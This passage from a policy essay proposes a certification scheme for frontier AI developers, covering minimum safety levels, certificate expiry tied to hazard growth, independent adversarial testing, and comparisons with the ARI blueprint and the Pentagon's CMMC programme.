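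In his November essay, Amodei proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving themselves without human involvement), and "pacing the frontier of AI". The first three would help a certifier measure risk, and the last two would slow the growth of the hazard. He also calls for blocking models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Together, these proposals come close to requiring both a minimum level of safety and improvement. They are an early outline, and their effect would depend on who decides how much safety each new capability requires.

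Under ARI's blueprint, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every covered developer's framework, with advice from industry and independent researchers. The regulator would update the standards regularly. It could relax a technical requirement that better safety methods had made unnecessary, but it could never lower the margin of safety below the one already set.

The blueprint also separates two checks that other schemes tend to merge. The first is whether a developer follows its framework, and the second is whether that framework meets the federal minimum. The company in the earlier example, which set its own risk limit at 50, would have passed the first check while its risk was 48, but its rules should have failed the second. ARI would eventually let accredited private firms take over much of the first check but would always leave the second to the government.

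This comes closest to Both, although the standard must improve rather than each developer's record. It may also bring back the ratchet effect. ARI writes that a developer that demonstrates stronger measures can prompt the regulator to raise the minimum, which gives developers a reason not to disclose good safeguards. The effect is probably smaller than in a scheme that compares a company only with its own past, because a higher minimum also binds competitors and gives an advantage to the developer that already meets it.

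The whole scheme would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Until then the minimum could only rise, but afterwards there might be no federal minimum.

### A specification

A certificate for AI developers could take the best parts of these schemes:

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Minimum level | The developer meets an externally set limit in every hazard area; no area can offset another, and an untested area fails |
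| Required rate | Safeguards improve at least as fast as the hazard grows |
| Baseline | Independent teams test the version in use, without warning, before the developer knows which attacks they will try |
| Expiry | The certificate ends on a fixed date, or sooner if the system's capability or use changes by a stated amount |
| Conditional status | Minor gaps only, once only, with a deadline and an outside check |
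| Withdrawal | Falling below the minimum suspends the certificate automatically and publicly; a new assessment is needed to restore it |

The minimum level protects people now. The required rate matters because a certificate covers a period, and the hazard may grow before it ends.

The expiry date can follow from the developer's margin. Suppose the hazard doubles every T months and safeguards don't improve. If the current risk is R and the limit is L, the risk will reach the limit after

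T × log₂(L/R) months.

With a limit of 15 and a hazard that doubles every eight months, a developer at 5 has almost 13 months before reaching the limit, one at 10 has 4.7 months, and one at 14 has about 24 days. The certifier gives no credit for improvements the developer expects to make. Once the developer makes them, she can measure the risk again and issue a new certificate.

This arrangement also weakens the ratchet effect. A developer that makes a large improvement early gets a longer certificate, so it has less reason to spread the improvement over several years.

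At renewal, the certifier checks the developer's rate of improvement. If the hazard doubles every eight months, the developer has to cut its safeguard failure rate by about 65% a year to keep its risk constant. If it can't, it can slow the hazard's growth by delaying a release, restricting who may use a model, or removing tools that make the model more dangerous. A developer whose hazard stays the same doesn't need to improve, as long as it stays under the limit.

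The certificate can also report when a developer improves faster than required, so that insurers can reward it, as Brundage suggests. But even very fast improvement would not make up for missing the minimum.

Because nobody can yet put all of a developer's risk on one scale, the certifier would have to use a substitute for each hazard. If a model lacks the dangerous ability, an inability argument would be enough. If it has the ability, its safeguards would have to withstand independent attackers with a stated amount of time, money and automated help. The regulator would raise those amounts as capabilities grew or attack tools improved. These substitutes would give a rougher guarantee than the formula suggests, and the certificate should state which one the certifier used for each hazard.

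For example, a certificate might report that two outside teams spent 500 hours each attacking a model's biological safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that the required minimum was 300 hours. It would name the model, its settings, its permitted uses (including use inside the company), the expiry date and the capability score that would reopen the assessment. A reader could see what the developer had achieved without having to trust that it would keep improving.

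Conditional status would suit a developer with a late training record or an incomplete incident log, but not one with weak protection of model weights or a known way around its biological safeguards. CMMC allows 180 days to close minor gaps, but a hazard that doubled every eight months would grow by about two-thirds in that time, so an AI certifier should probably allow less.

A developer whose certificate is withdrawn should at least have to stop claiming it and tell its customers. If a law made the certificate compulsory, the developer should also have to hold back new releases and limit internal use of the model. In an emergency, ARI would let senior officials halt a developer's activities immediately. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Suspension of the certificate should follow automatically from the test result, so that the certifier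 can't put off expelling a member, as OSHA did.

### Cost

Compliance can be expensive. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) cites an estimate that complying with CMMC would cost small businesses over $7 billion. The Pentagon feared that many of them would stop working for it. According to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), more than half of respondents to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause.

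An AI certificate could avoid most of this by covering only the largest developers. ARI would regulate only companies that had trained, or started to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Brundage and colleagues price a moderate audit at $1 million or more, which would be at least 1% of the training budget of a company at that spending threshold. The leading developers spend far more on training, so the audit would take a smaller share of their budgets.

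Delaying a release would cost much more than the audit. A developer that misses the minimum might have to hold back a finished model for much longer than Anthropic's six-week training delay while competitors sell theirs. Any minimum that has an effect imposes this cost. A compulsory rule would spread it more fairly than a voluntary one because competitors would face the same test, although foreign developers might not.

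### Feasibility

There may not be enough qualified auditors. Host (2026), in *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, reports that experts thought CMMC needed thousands of assessors when it had around 100. AI certification would need far fewer because it would cover a handful of companies, but the auditors would need rarer skills. ARI thinks no healthy market of private verifiers exists yet and would have the government do all the examinations at first.

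A single assessment also goes out of date. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and less dependent on assessments at one point in time. In October its reform task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Certificates that expire when capabilities change would solve part of this problem, but only if the developer reports the change or the certifier can detect it. For a model used only inside the company, detection probably requires evaluators with regular access.

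A harder objection is that nobody can show the chance of a catastrophe is below a strict limit. If the certifier demands proof, every developer may fail, and politicians may abandon the minimum as they abandoned the 100% target for schools. If it accepts weaker evidence, it may certify a dangerous system.

She can partly avoid this by stating a minimum that testers can check, such as resistance to a given attack, and by claiming no more than the tests support. If she can't do even that, she should refuse to issue the certificate. A government might still let the developer operate, because the benefits seem worth the risk or because competitors abroad won't stop. But it would have to defend that decision openly, without a certificate suggesting that someone had found the system safe.

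### Who sets the minimum

Developers know the most about their systems but also have the most to gain from an easy standard. A regulator is more independent but may know less, and the industry can lobby it. ARI would let developers contribute evidence but leave the decision to the regulator.

It may help to separate the political question of how much risk the public should bear from the mostly technical question of which tests correspond to that level of risk. A legislature or an accountable regulator should set the level of risk, and developers, academics and government laboratories can all help choose the tests. A company could then criticize a test's design without also choosing how much danger other people should accept.

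The government would need to publish its criteria. ARI writes that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A developer can't plan to meet a minimum it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is applying the same minimum to every developer. A published minimum might still be too low, but people could at least argue about where it should be set.
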